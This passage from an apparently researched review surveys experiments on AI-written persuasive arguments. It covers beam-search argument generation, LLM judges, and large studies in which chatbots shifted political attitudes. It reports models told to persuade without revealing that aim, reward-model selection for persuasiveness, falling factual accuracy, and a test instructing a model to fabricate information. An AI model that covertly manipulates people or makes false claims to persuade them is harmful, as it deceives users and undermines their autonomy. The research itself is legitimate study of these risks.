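The program then keeps the best candidates and extends them, a method called beam search. In the main experiment, each argument had three steps, the controller tried 100 actions at a time, and the program kept up to 250 candidates. The first step produced 100 openings, and the program kept them all. Extending each in 100 ways gave 10,000 candidates, of which the program kept 250. Extending those gave 25,000, and it again kept 250. In total, the generator wrote 35,100 steps. It would have written just over a million if the program had kept every candidate. With only 100 actions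 to choose from, the controller had little to exclude, so the evaluator did nearly all the selecting.

Finally, the generator turns the steps into a finished argument. The researchers used the strictest setting for their main results. In this setting, the generator copies the steps almost word for word and may add only short transitions and a brief introduction or conclusion. Twenty runs of the whole procedure produced 5,000 arguments on each topic.

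### How reliably the choices reached the text

To test the control, the researchers took 1,000 arguments about plastics and had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, answer 13 yes-or-no questions about each. Of the individual steps, 99.7% had the intended structure and 87.8% had the intended theme. In the finished arguments, the figures were 96.2% for structure and 93.5% for theme, and 87.9% of the arguments kept the steps in order.

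The near-perfect figure for structure means less than it seems to, because the program had already written the opening words and the question given to GPT-5-mini included the words to expect. An argument that begins with "Therefore" could easily pass this check, even though it has nothing to draw a conclusion from. The researchers acknowledge that such openings are unnatural. The figure for themes is more informative, since the model could fail to follow the note. If the failures were independent, all three steps would have the right theme in 0.878³, or 68%, of arguments. The figure for themes in finished arguments is higher, probably because that check only required the theme to appear somewhere in the text.

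Control over themes also depends on how specific the themes are. When the researchers replaced the ten themes about plastics with general ones, such as ethical principles or feasibility, steps followed the assigned theme only 49.8% of the time, and only 2.7% of the time for "justice and fairness". The checker may account for part of the problem, because almost any argument about plastic waste touches on fairness but few are clearly about it. Either way, a researcher who wants to compare the same abstract themes across many political issues can't assume that the texts contain them.

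Making the prose more natural weakened the control. When the researchers let the model lightly rephrase its steps, the share of intended structures that remained in the finished argument fell from 96.2% to 67.1%, and only 64.7% of arguments kept the intended order. When the model could reorganize the material freely, 80.0% kept the order. The researchers could not explain why the order held better with more freedom, and suggest that the instructions for the looser settings need more work.

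### Asking for a style instead of forcing it

Most studies control style with an instruction alone. *“Reasoning” with Rhetoric* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2025) presents Counterfire, a set of 38,000 replies that language models wrote to posts on ChangeMyView. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and are all old by now. An earlier version, *Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024), describes the set-up in detail. Each prompt contained a post, some evidence from Wikipedia or news articles, and one of three style instructions. The plain instruction was to use the evidence and be convincing. The second was to ask questions that would draw out the reader's opinions, and the third was to use fact-checking, common ground and references.

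Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask questions had a clear effect on its replies. An automatic classifier scored them 0.49 for this style, compared with 0.09 for replies to the plain instruction. Instructing the model to report facts had no clear effect, as the score for that style was 0.24 with this instruction and 0.26 with the plain one. The two prompts may have been too similar, because the plain instruction also included a request for evidence. A researcher who compared the persuasiveness of these two sets of replies without checking the texts might have concluded that reporting facts makes no difference to readers.

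Prompting for a style also seemed to reduce an argument's content. Word overlap with a reference counter-argument fell from 0.33 to 0.17 when the prompt asked for either style, and Verma and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 included fewer specific details as the style varied more. Word overlap is a crude measure of content, because a reply can make the same point in other words. But if chattier arguments are also vaguer, vagueness is another confounder in experiments on style.

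In the earlier version, 1,879 people ranked replies and preferred the human-written ones to GPT-3.5's in both styles. That version also reports that readers preferred questions to evidence, but GPT-3.5's average rank was worse for questions (2.93) than for evidence (2.56; lower is better). The published version is safer to rely on. In it, Verma and colleagues found that readers preferred styled replies to unstyled ones, and that GPT-3.5 did well among the models but fell short of human writers.

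### Checking what else changed

GPT-5-mini's 13 questions covered only the features the program had specified, so they can't show whether other features also changed. A step that opens with "For example" will often name a place and may include a figure, and either could be what impresses the reader.

*Persuasion Index* offers a cheap way to look for such side effects. It scores a text on 15 dimensions, including evidence, politeness, sentiment and urgency, using 55 cues that a program finds with word lists and simple rules. For most cues, the program counts the matches per 100 tokens, r, and converts the count into a score between 0 and 1:

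score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

Two matches give a score of 0.63, four give 0.86 and eight give 0.98, so each further match adds less. The score for a dimension is the average of its cue scores. When the researchers showed people a high-scoring and a low-scoring text, people picked the high-scoring one as having more of the feature in 86.2% of 289 comparisons.

A researcher could use this tool to score the plastics arguments with and without examples. If the two groups also differed in the density of names and numbers, the researcher would know to adjust for that difference or rewrite the texts. The STATe experiments adjusted for length but did not include a wider check of this kind.

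The index can reveal a confounder, but a clean result is only weak evidence that there is none. It counts surface cues, misses irony and implied meaning, and does not test whether a claim is true or an inference valid. Two arguments can have identical scores even when one gives a much better reason than the other. The index therefore can't verify that only the intended features vary, which is the use its developers recommend.

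*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* takes a more direct approach by keeping the content fixed. The researchers used 8,485 submissions to a machine learning conference to generate more than 250,000 texts that kept each submission's substance but varied its rhetoric, and a language model compared the texts in pairs. Papers with more visionary framing later received more citations and media attention, even after the researchers controlled for the reviewers' assessments. STATe can't separate rhetoric from substance this way, because each new structure or theme also leads the model to make new claims.

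### Predicting quality from the sequence of choices

The researchers next asked which choices were associated with stronger arguments. They generated 5,000 arguments on each of five topics, and a language model compared 50,000 random pairs per topic, so each argument appeared in about 20 comparisons. They calculated Bradley–Terry scores from the results. GPT-5-mini judged three of the topics, and models from Google and Anthropic judged one each.

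Their simpler regression looks only at what an argument contains. Each action a, meaning here a single structure or theme, has a switch, 1(a), which equals 1 if the action occurs anywhere in the argument and 0 if it does not:

score = α + Σ β(a) · 1(a) + error

Here α is a baseline and β(a) is the amount that action a adds to the score. This presence-only model does not include the order of actions, so it predicts the same score for an argument that opens with a condition, gives an example and then concludes as for one with the same parts in reverse.

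The sequential model has switches for where each action occurs, which action follows which, and which structure goes with which theme:

score = α + Σ β(a, k) · 1(a at step k) + Σ γ(a, b, k) · 1(a at step k) · 1(b at step k+1) + Σ δ(s, t, k) · 1(structure s at step k) · 1(theme t at step k) + error

A product of two switches equals 1 only when both are on. In the third term, a and b are either two structures or two themes. With invented numbers, giving an example might add 0.2 to the score in the second step but subtract 0.1 in the first, and it might add another 0.1 when it directly follows a step that cites evidence. The example would then add 0.3 to an argument that cites evidence first and gives the example second, but subtract 0.1 from an argument that opens with it.

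For three steps, this makes 60 switches for position, 400 for transitions and 300 for pairs of structure and theme. The researchers had only 3,000 arguments per topic to fit them to, since they kept the other 2,000 for testing. An ordinary regression with 760 switches would fit a lot of noise, so they used the LASSO, which looks for the coefficients that minimize

(1/2N) Σ (score − prediction)² + λ Σ |coefficient|

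The first part is the usual squared error over N arguments. The second part penalizes the size of the coefficients, which sets those that contribute little to exactly zero. A larger λ removes more of them.

The table gives each model's R², the share of the variation in the test arguments' scores that the model predicts. All the models include argument length.

| Topic | Length only | Plus presence of structures and themes | Sequential model |
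|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on single-use plastics | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Minimum age of 16 for social media | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Universal basic income | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Abolishing standardized tests | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Tax on meat | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The sequential model did better on every topic, with gains ranging from 0.02 for social media to 0.12 for standardized tests. A researcher who only counts themes, as AutoPersuade did, therefore misses something these judges respond to. The gain can't all be credited to order, because the sequential model also uses information about which structure carried which theme, and the researchers don't report how much each kind of information added.

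Length was by far the best single predictor, alone accounting for roughly half to two thirds of the variation, even though the program was designed to vary structure and theme. This probably reflects the judges as much as the arguments, since language models are known to favour longer texts.

The gain from order also depended on the stilted, near-verbatim prose of the strict setting. When the language model could reorganize its steps freely, the sequential model improved on the presence-only model by less than 0.03 on every topic, and by only about 0.001 on two of them. The language model may have undone the planned sequence while rewriting, which would explain the small gain. If the order effect disappears whenever the text reads naturally, it would be of little use to a speechwriter, although studying it might still help explain how readers follow an argument.

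The test arguments were not used to train the regression, but they were not wholly independent of the training arguments. Each run of the search produced 250 arguments, many of which shared their first one or two steps, and the researchers split the arguments into training and test sets at random instead of by run. The figures therefore measure how well the regression predicts further arguments from the same runs. Predictions for a new run might be worse.

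### Searching for sequences nobody had tried

A stricter test is whether the regression can find good arguments the program has not yet written. Three steps with 100 possible actions each allow a million sequences, and the 5,000 arguments on plastics covered at most half a percent of them. The researchers used the regression to score every sequence, took the 50 highest-scoring ones that were missing from the data, and generated five arguments from each.

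The researchers compared these 250 targeted arguments with three other groups of 250. The first group followed untried sequences chosen at random. The second used only the three themes with the highest coefficients in a presence-only regression, in random order and with random structures, to imitate what a topic model might recommend. The third was the top 5% of the original 5,000. In each comparison, they controlled for length by matching each targeted argument with one from the other group that was within five characters of its length, and dropped those without a match.

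The targeted arguments won 78.7% of comparisons with the random arguments (95% interval 73.9 to 83.2) and 63.3% of those with the theme-only arguments (57.3 to 69.2). Choosing good themes therefore accounts for part of the advantage, and choosing where and how to use them adds to it. These results are better evidence for the sequential model than the table of R² values, because the comparisons used new texts and controlled length more tightly.

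The targeted arguments also beat the original top 5%, winning 68.0% of the time, but that result is harder to interpret. The best originals were unusually long, so matching for length left only 102 of the 250, mostly the shorter ones. The researchers had also picked these originals for their high scores, some of which must have been due to luck. In the two looser settings, the targeted arguments won only 36% and 31% of comparisons with the top originals, though they still beat the random and theme-only arguments in both.

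This search looks like progress over AutoPersuade, whose generated arguments showed no advantage over the good arguments they came from. The comparison is uncertain, though, because a language model judged the search's arguments, while people judged AutoPersuade's. The search's developers warn that others could use it to manipulate people.

### How far to trust a language model as the judge

The researchers checked GPT-5-mini's judgments against those of 288 people in the United States. Each person read ten of 50 pairs of arguments for the plastics ban and chose the more persuasive argument in each pair. GPT-5-mini's choice matched the majority's on 72% of the pairs. Two randomly chosen people agreed only 56% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

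Comparing these two percentages makes the model look better than it was, because the majority choice of nearly 60 people varies much less than one person's choice. A fairer comparison is with how often a single person sided with the majority, which was 65% of the time. The model's 72% is higher, but it comes from only 50 pairs, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way. On this evidence, GPT-5-mini was about as good as one typical reader at predicting what most readers would choose.

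The researchers also emphasize a comparison in which they removed one person at a time and checked whether the model agreed with the remaining people at least as well as that person had. It did in 84.1% of cases. However, ties count in the model's favor, including every case where it and the person chose the same argument. Tossing a coin would therefore score about 67%, since the coin would fall behind only when the person sided with the majority (65% of the time) and the coin did not (half the time). The model clearly beat chance, but its 84.1% should be compared with that 67%.

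Results from outside the laboratory are less encouraging. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, from August 2026, tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of successful and unsuccessful replies from ChangeMyView. Each model read one reply at a time and, in the role of the original poster, judged whether it would have changed their view. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, with GPT-5.5 the most accurate, while guessing would give 50%. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so averaging their verdicts would not solve the problem.

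Differences between the two tasks could explain the gap. Choosing between two arguments for the same position is easier than predicting whether a stranger will change their mind, which depends on what that person already believes. A reply may also have persuaded a poster who didn't say so, in which case a model that judged correctly would be marked wrong. Even a very good judge would probably score well below 100% on the Reddit task.

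The models' biases towards similar wording and signs of credibility are a bigger problem for STATe than the number of errors. Both people and models favoured long replies and replies with links, but confident wording made a clear difference only to people. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, although these were only about 1% of the replies.

A search that uses such a judge will favor whatever the judge scores highly. If GPT-5-mini shares the general preference for signs of credibility, the regression could overrate steps that open with "Evidence shows that", even when no evidence follows. The preference for similarity might also reinforce a tendency in models' own writing. *AI Argues Differently* (2025) compared replies by people and by three models on ChangeMyView and found that the models' replies had a less varied vocabulary, resembled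 textbook arguments and matched the style of the original post more closely. If one model writes this way and another scores such writing highly, the generated arguments could score well while moving away from what persuades people.

The check with 288 people does not settle whether this happened. It covered only one topic and one judge, whose choices could have matched people's partly because both prefer longer arguments. Nobody repeated the search for untried sequences with human readers, so the 78.7% and 63.3% measure only GPT-5-mini's preferences.

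### Why the results are associations

Bamberger and colleagues do not claim that any structure or theme causes an argument to do better. Their program kept the candidates that its evaluator scored highly instead of choosing actions at random, and this selection can distort the comparison. Suppose "In conclusion" is a poor way to open an argument. Most arguments that open with it will drop out during the search, and the few that remain will be those in which the model happened to write something unusually good, so "In conclusion" will look better than it is.

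The remedy is to choose each action at random and keep every argument, however the evaluator rates it. The program could do this without major changes, and the researchers propose it as a next step. This experiment would estimate the effect of telling the model to give an example in the second step. To learn why examples help, researchers would still need to check what else changes when the model gives one.

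The facts in the arguments are another source of variation. The model has no way to look up facts, so its claims come from memory or from the researchers' notes. The note for the recycling theme, for example, says that the world recycles less than 10% of its plastic. One theme may therefore win because its note contains a striking fact, or because the model invented one and the judge didn't check it. *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that giving models information from the web made their counter-arguments more factual and more persuasive. Adding a search tool to STATe could therefore improve the arguments, but the quality of the search results would vary from one argument to the next.

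The method also requires a model that lets users write the beginning of its answer. The main commercial services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't offer this in the form the method requires, but anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose files are available to download, can do it. The researchers used a fairly small open-weight model, so their results don't show how well the strongest current models would write under the same control.

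Above all, the experiments did not measure attitude change. The 288 participants compared arguments for banning single-use plastics, but the results don't show whether any participant became more supportive of a ban. The regression would work equally well with human responses, and the main obstacle is cost. At ten comparisons per person, the 50,000 comparisons for one topic would require 5,000 people and cost about $25,000 at the rate the researchers paid. Measuring attitude change would cost even more.

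## Eight persuasion strategies tested in live political conversations

The experiments on veganism and plastics measured which arguments people or language models preferred. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited enough people to measure attitude change directly. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political positions with adults in Britain and randomly varied the model, its training and its rhetorical strategy. The study, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and several universities, appeared in *Science* in December 2025.

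Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people held more than 91,000 conversations in which a model tried to persuade them. The paper reports 76,977 participants because it counts people once per experiment, and some joined more than one of the three.

### How the experiments measured attitude change

Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each first read a political position, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported it, how much they agreed that it was a bad idea, and how much they agreed that it would have good consequences. The researchers subtracted the second answer from 100 and then averaged the three. Someone who answered 40, 70 and 50 would have an attitude score of 40, the average of 40, 30 and 50.

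Most people then talked with a model that argued for the position, whatever they already thought of it. It was told to make supporters agree more strongly and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. People in the control group mostly chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or iPhones. Participants could stop after two turns and receive their full fee, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

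The effect of a conversation is the difference in final attitudes between the people who had it and the control group, after adjusting for their first answers. If both groups start at 58, and the conversation group ends at 68 and the control group at 59, the effect is 9 points.

A program randomly and independently chose the position, the model, the strategy, and whether the model received information about the participant. This largely prevents a strategy from doing well just because better models used it or because it came up on easier issues. People on Prolific aren't representative of the British public, but weighting the results by age, sex and education hardly changed the main comparison between models.

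The models ranged from a version of Alibaba's Qwen small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so the effect sizes may be out of date.

### The eight prompts

Each strategy was a paragraph of instructions added to the model's prompt. The table summarizes each one and gives its average effect compared with the basic prompt, which named no strategy.

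| Prompt | Main instruction | Difference from basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Give new facts, studies and expert opinions, clearly explained, and build a logical case | +2.29 |
| Mega | Mix any of the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut every objection | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or respected ones, agree | +0.04 |
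| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about particular people | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the person's moral values and present the position as serving them | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before giving any arguments | −1.53 |

The information prompt moved attitudes by 10.60 points compared with the control group, and the basic prompt moved them by 8.34, so asking for facts made the models 27% more persuasive than the basic prompt did. Deep canvassing, the weakest strategy, still moved attitudes by about 7 points. Most of the effect therefore came from having any persuasive conversation, and the choice of strategy changed it by up to about 4 points.

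The debate prompt listed 13 of Blumenau and Lauderdale's 14 kinds of rhetoric, leaving out ad hominem attacks, which had done worst in their experiment. The mega prompt included a description of the information strategy but did worse than the information prompt alone. The models evidently did not reliably pick the most effective approach when they had a choice.

The ranking varied across the four sets of conversations, two of which came from the first experiment because each participant had two conversations. The information prompt ranked first in three sets, but the debate prompt did better in the other (+1.97 against +1.41), which covered only ten issues. Deep canvassing did particularly badly in the third experiment, which used only leading commercial models, falling 3.47 points behind the basic prompt.

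Deep canvassing and moral reframing come from research on conversations between people, and these results don't show that they fail in that setting. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such strategies may work less well when an AI uses them, for instance because people find the AI less empathetic. Limited time may also have mattered, since both prompts had the model begin by asking about the person's views or values, which leaves less room for arguments in a seven-turn conversation.

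As a manipulation check, GPT-4o rated how strongly each strategy was present in 1,000 of the conversations. For every prompt, the intended strategy received the highest average rating. No human ratings confirmed this, and the check can't show whether a prompt also changed other things, such as reply length.

### Conversations, single messages and what remained after a month

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversations were about 50% more persuasive than a single message from the same model. A message by GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a message moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and a conversation by 3.6 points more.

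A nine-minute conversation may persuade people for reasons other than the back-and-forth itself. It contains more arguments than a 200-word message, and people spend longer thinking about the issue. Separating these explanations would require comparing the conversation with a written message of the same length.

A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their attitudes again and found that part of the effect of one short conversation had lasted. Conversations with GPT-4o on the ten issues had initially moved the people who answered by 8.8 points, and 3.2 points (36%) remained. For conversations on the wider set of issues, 3.7 of the original 9.0 points (42%) remained.

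The single message's effect lasted better than the conversation's. It fell from 6.1 points to 3.0 after a month, close to the conversation's 3.2. This result appears in the paper's supplement and isn't discussed in the main text. The comparison is too imprecise to rule out an advantage of about a point for the conversation. Still, there is little evidence here that a conversation changes opinions more than a short text does when measured a month later.

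People who have just heard nine minutes of arguments for one side may guess what the researchers hope to see and adjust their answers. This could inflate the immediate effect, but it is a less likely explanation for a difference that persists at the follow-up a month later.

### Larger models and different training

Larger models were more persuasive. In one experiment, the smallest Qwen model moved attitudes by 1.2 points, while the largest version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, moved them by 8.7. The researchers had trained both for conversation on the same 100,000 example dialogues. Across all models, a tenfold increase in initial training computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

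Post-training, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a chatbot, could matter more than model size. In the third experiment, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times as much to gain 3.5 points from size alone. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained the two versions, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer one more persuasive.

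Among models with their developers' own post-training, size made no reliable difference to persuasiveness (0.32 points per tenfold increase, 95% interval −1.18 to 1.85). The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger.

### Picking the most persuasive of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. One method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that they trained on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict how much a conversation would change a person's mind. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so the reward model learned to predict the final effect from an unfinished exchange. To keep it from memorizing the examples, they also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the person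 would rate the conversation.

The language model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn of a live conversation in the second experiment, and 20 in the third. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply. Unlike the evaluator in STATe, this reward model learned from recorded changes in people's attitudes.

The benefit depends on how much the candidates differ and how well the reward model can tell them apart. If the persuasive effects of the candidates follow a bell curve, the expected gain per reply is roughly

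gain = ρ × σ × m(k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and ρ is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores. The last factor, m(k), is the expected highest value among k random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20. Suppose σ is 0.5 points and ρ is 0.4. Choosing from 12 replies then gains 0.33 points per turn, and choosing from 20 gains 0.37. If the gains added up over seven turns, 12 candidates would yield about 2.3 points. Generating many more candidates adds little, and the gain is also small when the candidates are nearly identical, because σ is then small.

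In the second experiment, selecting among candidate replies raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 5.9 to 9.0 points, close to the 8.6 points of the August 2024 GPT-4o. The effect of the 405-billion-parameter Llama rose from 7.6 to 9.8. Commercial models gained less, 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar.

Fine-tuning was less successful. The researchers trained the Llama models further on about 9,000 conversations in which people had changed their minds more than expected, but this added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One person's change of mind is a noisy measure of how persuasive a conversation was, so many of the examples may have been ordinary conversations with unusually persuadable people.

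The experiment only partly supports Hackenburg and colleagues' conclusion that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. The small Llama model could run on a laptop, but the reward model that chose its replies was a fine-tuned GPT-4o running on OpenAI's service. The reward model's training data came from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone copying the method would need similar data and their own reward model, and the experiment didn't test whether a small reward model would work.

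### Counting the facts in a conversation

Because the information prompt succeeded, the researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to search every message for such claims, and it extracted 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average counts correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (r = 0.87).

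The researchers then compared the average number of claims under each prompt with the average attitude afterwards. Comparing individual conversations would have been misleading, because people who are interested in a topic may be easier to persuade and may also talk for longer, which produces more claims. The program assigned prompts at random, so comparing prompts avoids this problem.

Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade people more. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change (0.23 to 0.38). In a broader analysis that also covered differences between models and training methods, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness.

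Participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" correlated with persuasion even more strongly across the prompts, at 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00). However, people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned something.

### Why the count does not prove that facts persuade

The researchers assigned prompts at random, so the experiment shows that the information prompt caused more attitude change than the basic prompt. They didn't randomize the number of claims, so it doesn't show that the facts were responsible. The information prompt also told the model to use analogies, correct misconceptions, cite experts and sound authoritative. It may have made the replies longer too, and the analysis of claims doesn't adjust for length. In Fong and Grimmer's terms, the number of claims is a latent treatment that varied along with several others.

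Some results also fit poorly with the idea that the number of claims determines persuasiveness. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced 12 claims per conversation and the basic prompt only 4, yet the norms prompt was 0.9 points less persuasive. A claim that most people support a policy may be less persuasive than a claim that the policy works.

The persuasive effect per claim also varied. In the third experiment, the information prompt added about 17 claims and 2.8 points compared with the basic prompt, or 0.16 points per claim. In the second conversation of the first experiment, it added only 6 claims but nearly as many points, or 0.41 per claim. Either additional facts persuade less once a person has heard a dozen, or something else in the prompt caused much of the effect.

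Selection by the reward model is the clearest exception. It raised the Llama models' effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points, leaving nearly 2 points unexplained. The reward model may have selected for better claims, or for qualities unrelated to facts.

A more direct test would keep everything else the same and take the facts away, as some other experiments have tried to do.

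### More claims and more false ones

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% of all claims were accurate. The share was lower when models used the information prompt, as the results for the four models in the third experiment show. Each pair of figures gives the average for the other seven prompts first, then the figure for the information prompt.

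| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Attitude change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The number of false claims grew quickly because the model made more claims and a smaller share of them were accurate. The March 2025 GPT-4o made roughly 2 inaccurate claims per conversation under the other prompts and more than 10 under the information prompt. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 7 to 17. The information prompt didn't ask for false claims, but a model that has to keep producing new and striking facts may run out of true ones it can recall.

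The fall in accuracy within each experiment is more reliable than the exact percentages. The automatic ratings agreed well with those of the two fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), but all 198 messages in that test came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, which made few claims and was the most accurate of the four models. GPT-4.5's accuracy under the information prompt also differed between experiments, at 56% in the second and 72% in the third.

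Other ways of increasing persuasion also came with lower accuracy. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o's share was 12.5 points lower than the older one's. But persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Among models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive.

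To test whether false claims help persuade people or only accompany persuasion, the researchers told the large Llama model to use fabricated information in some conversations. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −1.74 to 0.28). This is weak evidence that lying doesn't help, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A proper test would need conversations with far more fabrication.

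The researchers also compared conditions with the same total number of claims but different numbers of inaccurate ones. A larger number of inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion in any of the experiments. In the third, each accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, and each inaccurate claim with a gain of only about 0.01. This may reflect differences between models. Grok-3, for example, made the most claims and the least accurate ones, and may have been less persuasive for other reasons.

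*Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a summary from the London School of Economics, says the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. The study found this pattern across some models, prompts and training methods, but did not compare individual arguments. The falsehoods seem more likely to be a by-product of producing so many claims than to be what persuades people. If so, a model with better access to facts might persuade people just as well without them.

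### Combining the most persuasive choices

Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues used their existing data to estimate how persuasive a model would be if someone combined the best choices of model, prompt, training and use of personal data. They used a statistical model to predict the effect of every combination in the data, then measured the actual attitude change in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. To avoid selecting conversations because of their own chance results, they based each prediction on data that excluded that conversation.

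The average effect in these 500 conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. A 26-point shift would move an opponent from 20 to 46 on the scale, just short of the midpoint. The models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

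The combination gained very little over its simplest components. GPT-4.5 with the information prompt reached 15.5 points in the third experiment, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model. Someone who wanted a highly persuasive chatbot in 2025 could have got nearly all of the effect, with no special training, by choosing a good commercial model and telling it to use facts. They would still have had to get people to talk to it, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider perhaps the most important obstacle outside an experiment, since few people may choose to spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot.

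## What happens when the model may not use facts, or must write at human speed

Telling a model to give facts made it more persuasive, but that prompt also changed other things, and nobody randomly assigned the number of claims each person read. Two more direct tests are to forbid the model to use facts, or to keep its instructions the same but give it less room for facts by making it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

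### Election chatbots without facts

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Science in Poland reports that the American effects were about four times as large as those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

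In Canada and Poland, the researchers tested how well a chatbot persuaded voters when it could not use facts. In the week before Canada's April 2025 election, more than 1,500 voters talked with a chatbot that supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. The effect was nearly three times the American one, but it fell by more than half when the chatbot could not refer to facts and data. In the two weeks before Poland's May 2025 presidential vote, more than 2,100 voters talked with a chatbot that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The effect was again almost three times the American one, and Czarnek told Polskie Radio that it dropped by 78% without facts. If "almost three times" means 10 or 11 points, about 2 points remained in Poland.

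Banning facts shows how well a model does without them, which makes it a stricter test than comparing prompts. In the earlier experiments, a model with the storytelling prompt did about as well as one with the basic prompt, but it could still put facts in its stories.

However, a ban on facts removes more than the facts themselves. If a voter asks what a candidate has done about housing, a model that must avoid specifics can't answer properly, so its reply may seem evasive or may not address what the voter cares about. The Canadian and Polish results therefore show that something that comes with facts is persuasive. It could be the information itself, its relevance, or the impression that the model knows its subject.

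The facts a model uses to persuade also do not have to be true. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made far more inaccurate claims, especially the pro-Trump model. AIhub also quotes him as saying that an argument can mislead with accurate claims by leaving things out. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects could differ in a real campaign.

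### Debunking without counterevidence

Costello and colleagues ran a similar test on conspiracy beliefs, which GPT-4 can weaken in a short conversation. For *Just the facts*, they divided 1,297 people among eight versions of the experiment. They told people in one version that the AI wanted to change their minds, and asked people in another to debate it. Other versions used a concise AI, or one that offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The conversations reduced belief in all of these versions. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

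The version that gave facts without trying to persuade worked, while the one that tried to persuade without using facts did not. The contrast is clear, but each of the eight versions had only about 160 people, so the researchers could have missed a small effect in the version without evidence or a modest loss of effectiveness in the concise one.

They also found that only the AI's reasoning-based tactics were significantly associated with changes in belief. People who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. Both findings are weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because the researchers did not randomly assign individual tactics and people may not know what changed their minds.

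Facts may also be especially effective against conspiracy theories. The belief that a government staged an attack is a claim about what happened, so evidence can contradict it. Support for a candidate depends partly on values and loyalties, so a chatbot may have more ways to influence it when it can't cite evidence.

### Laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters

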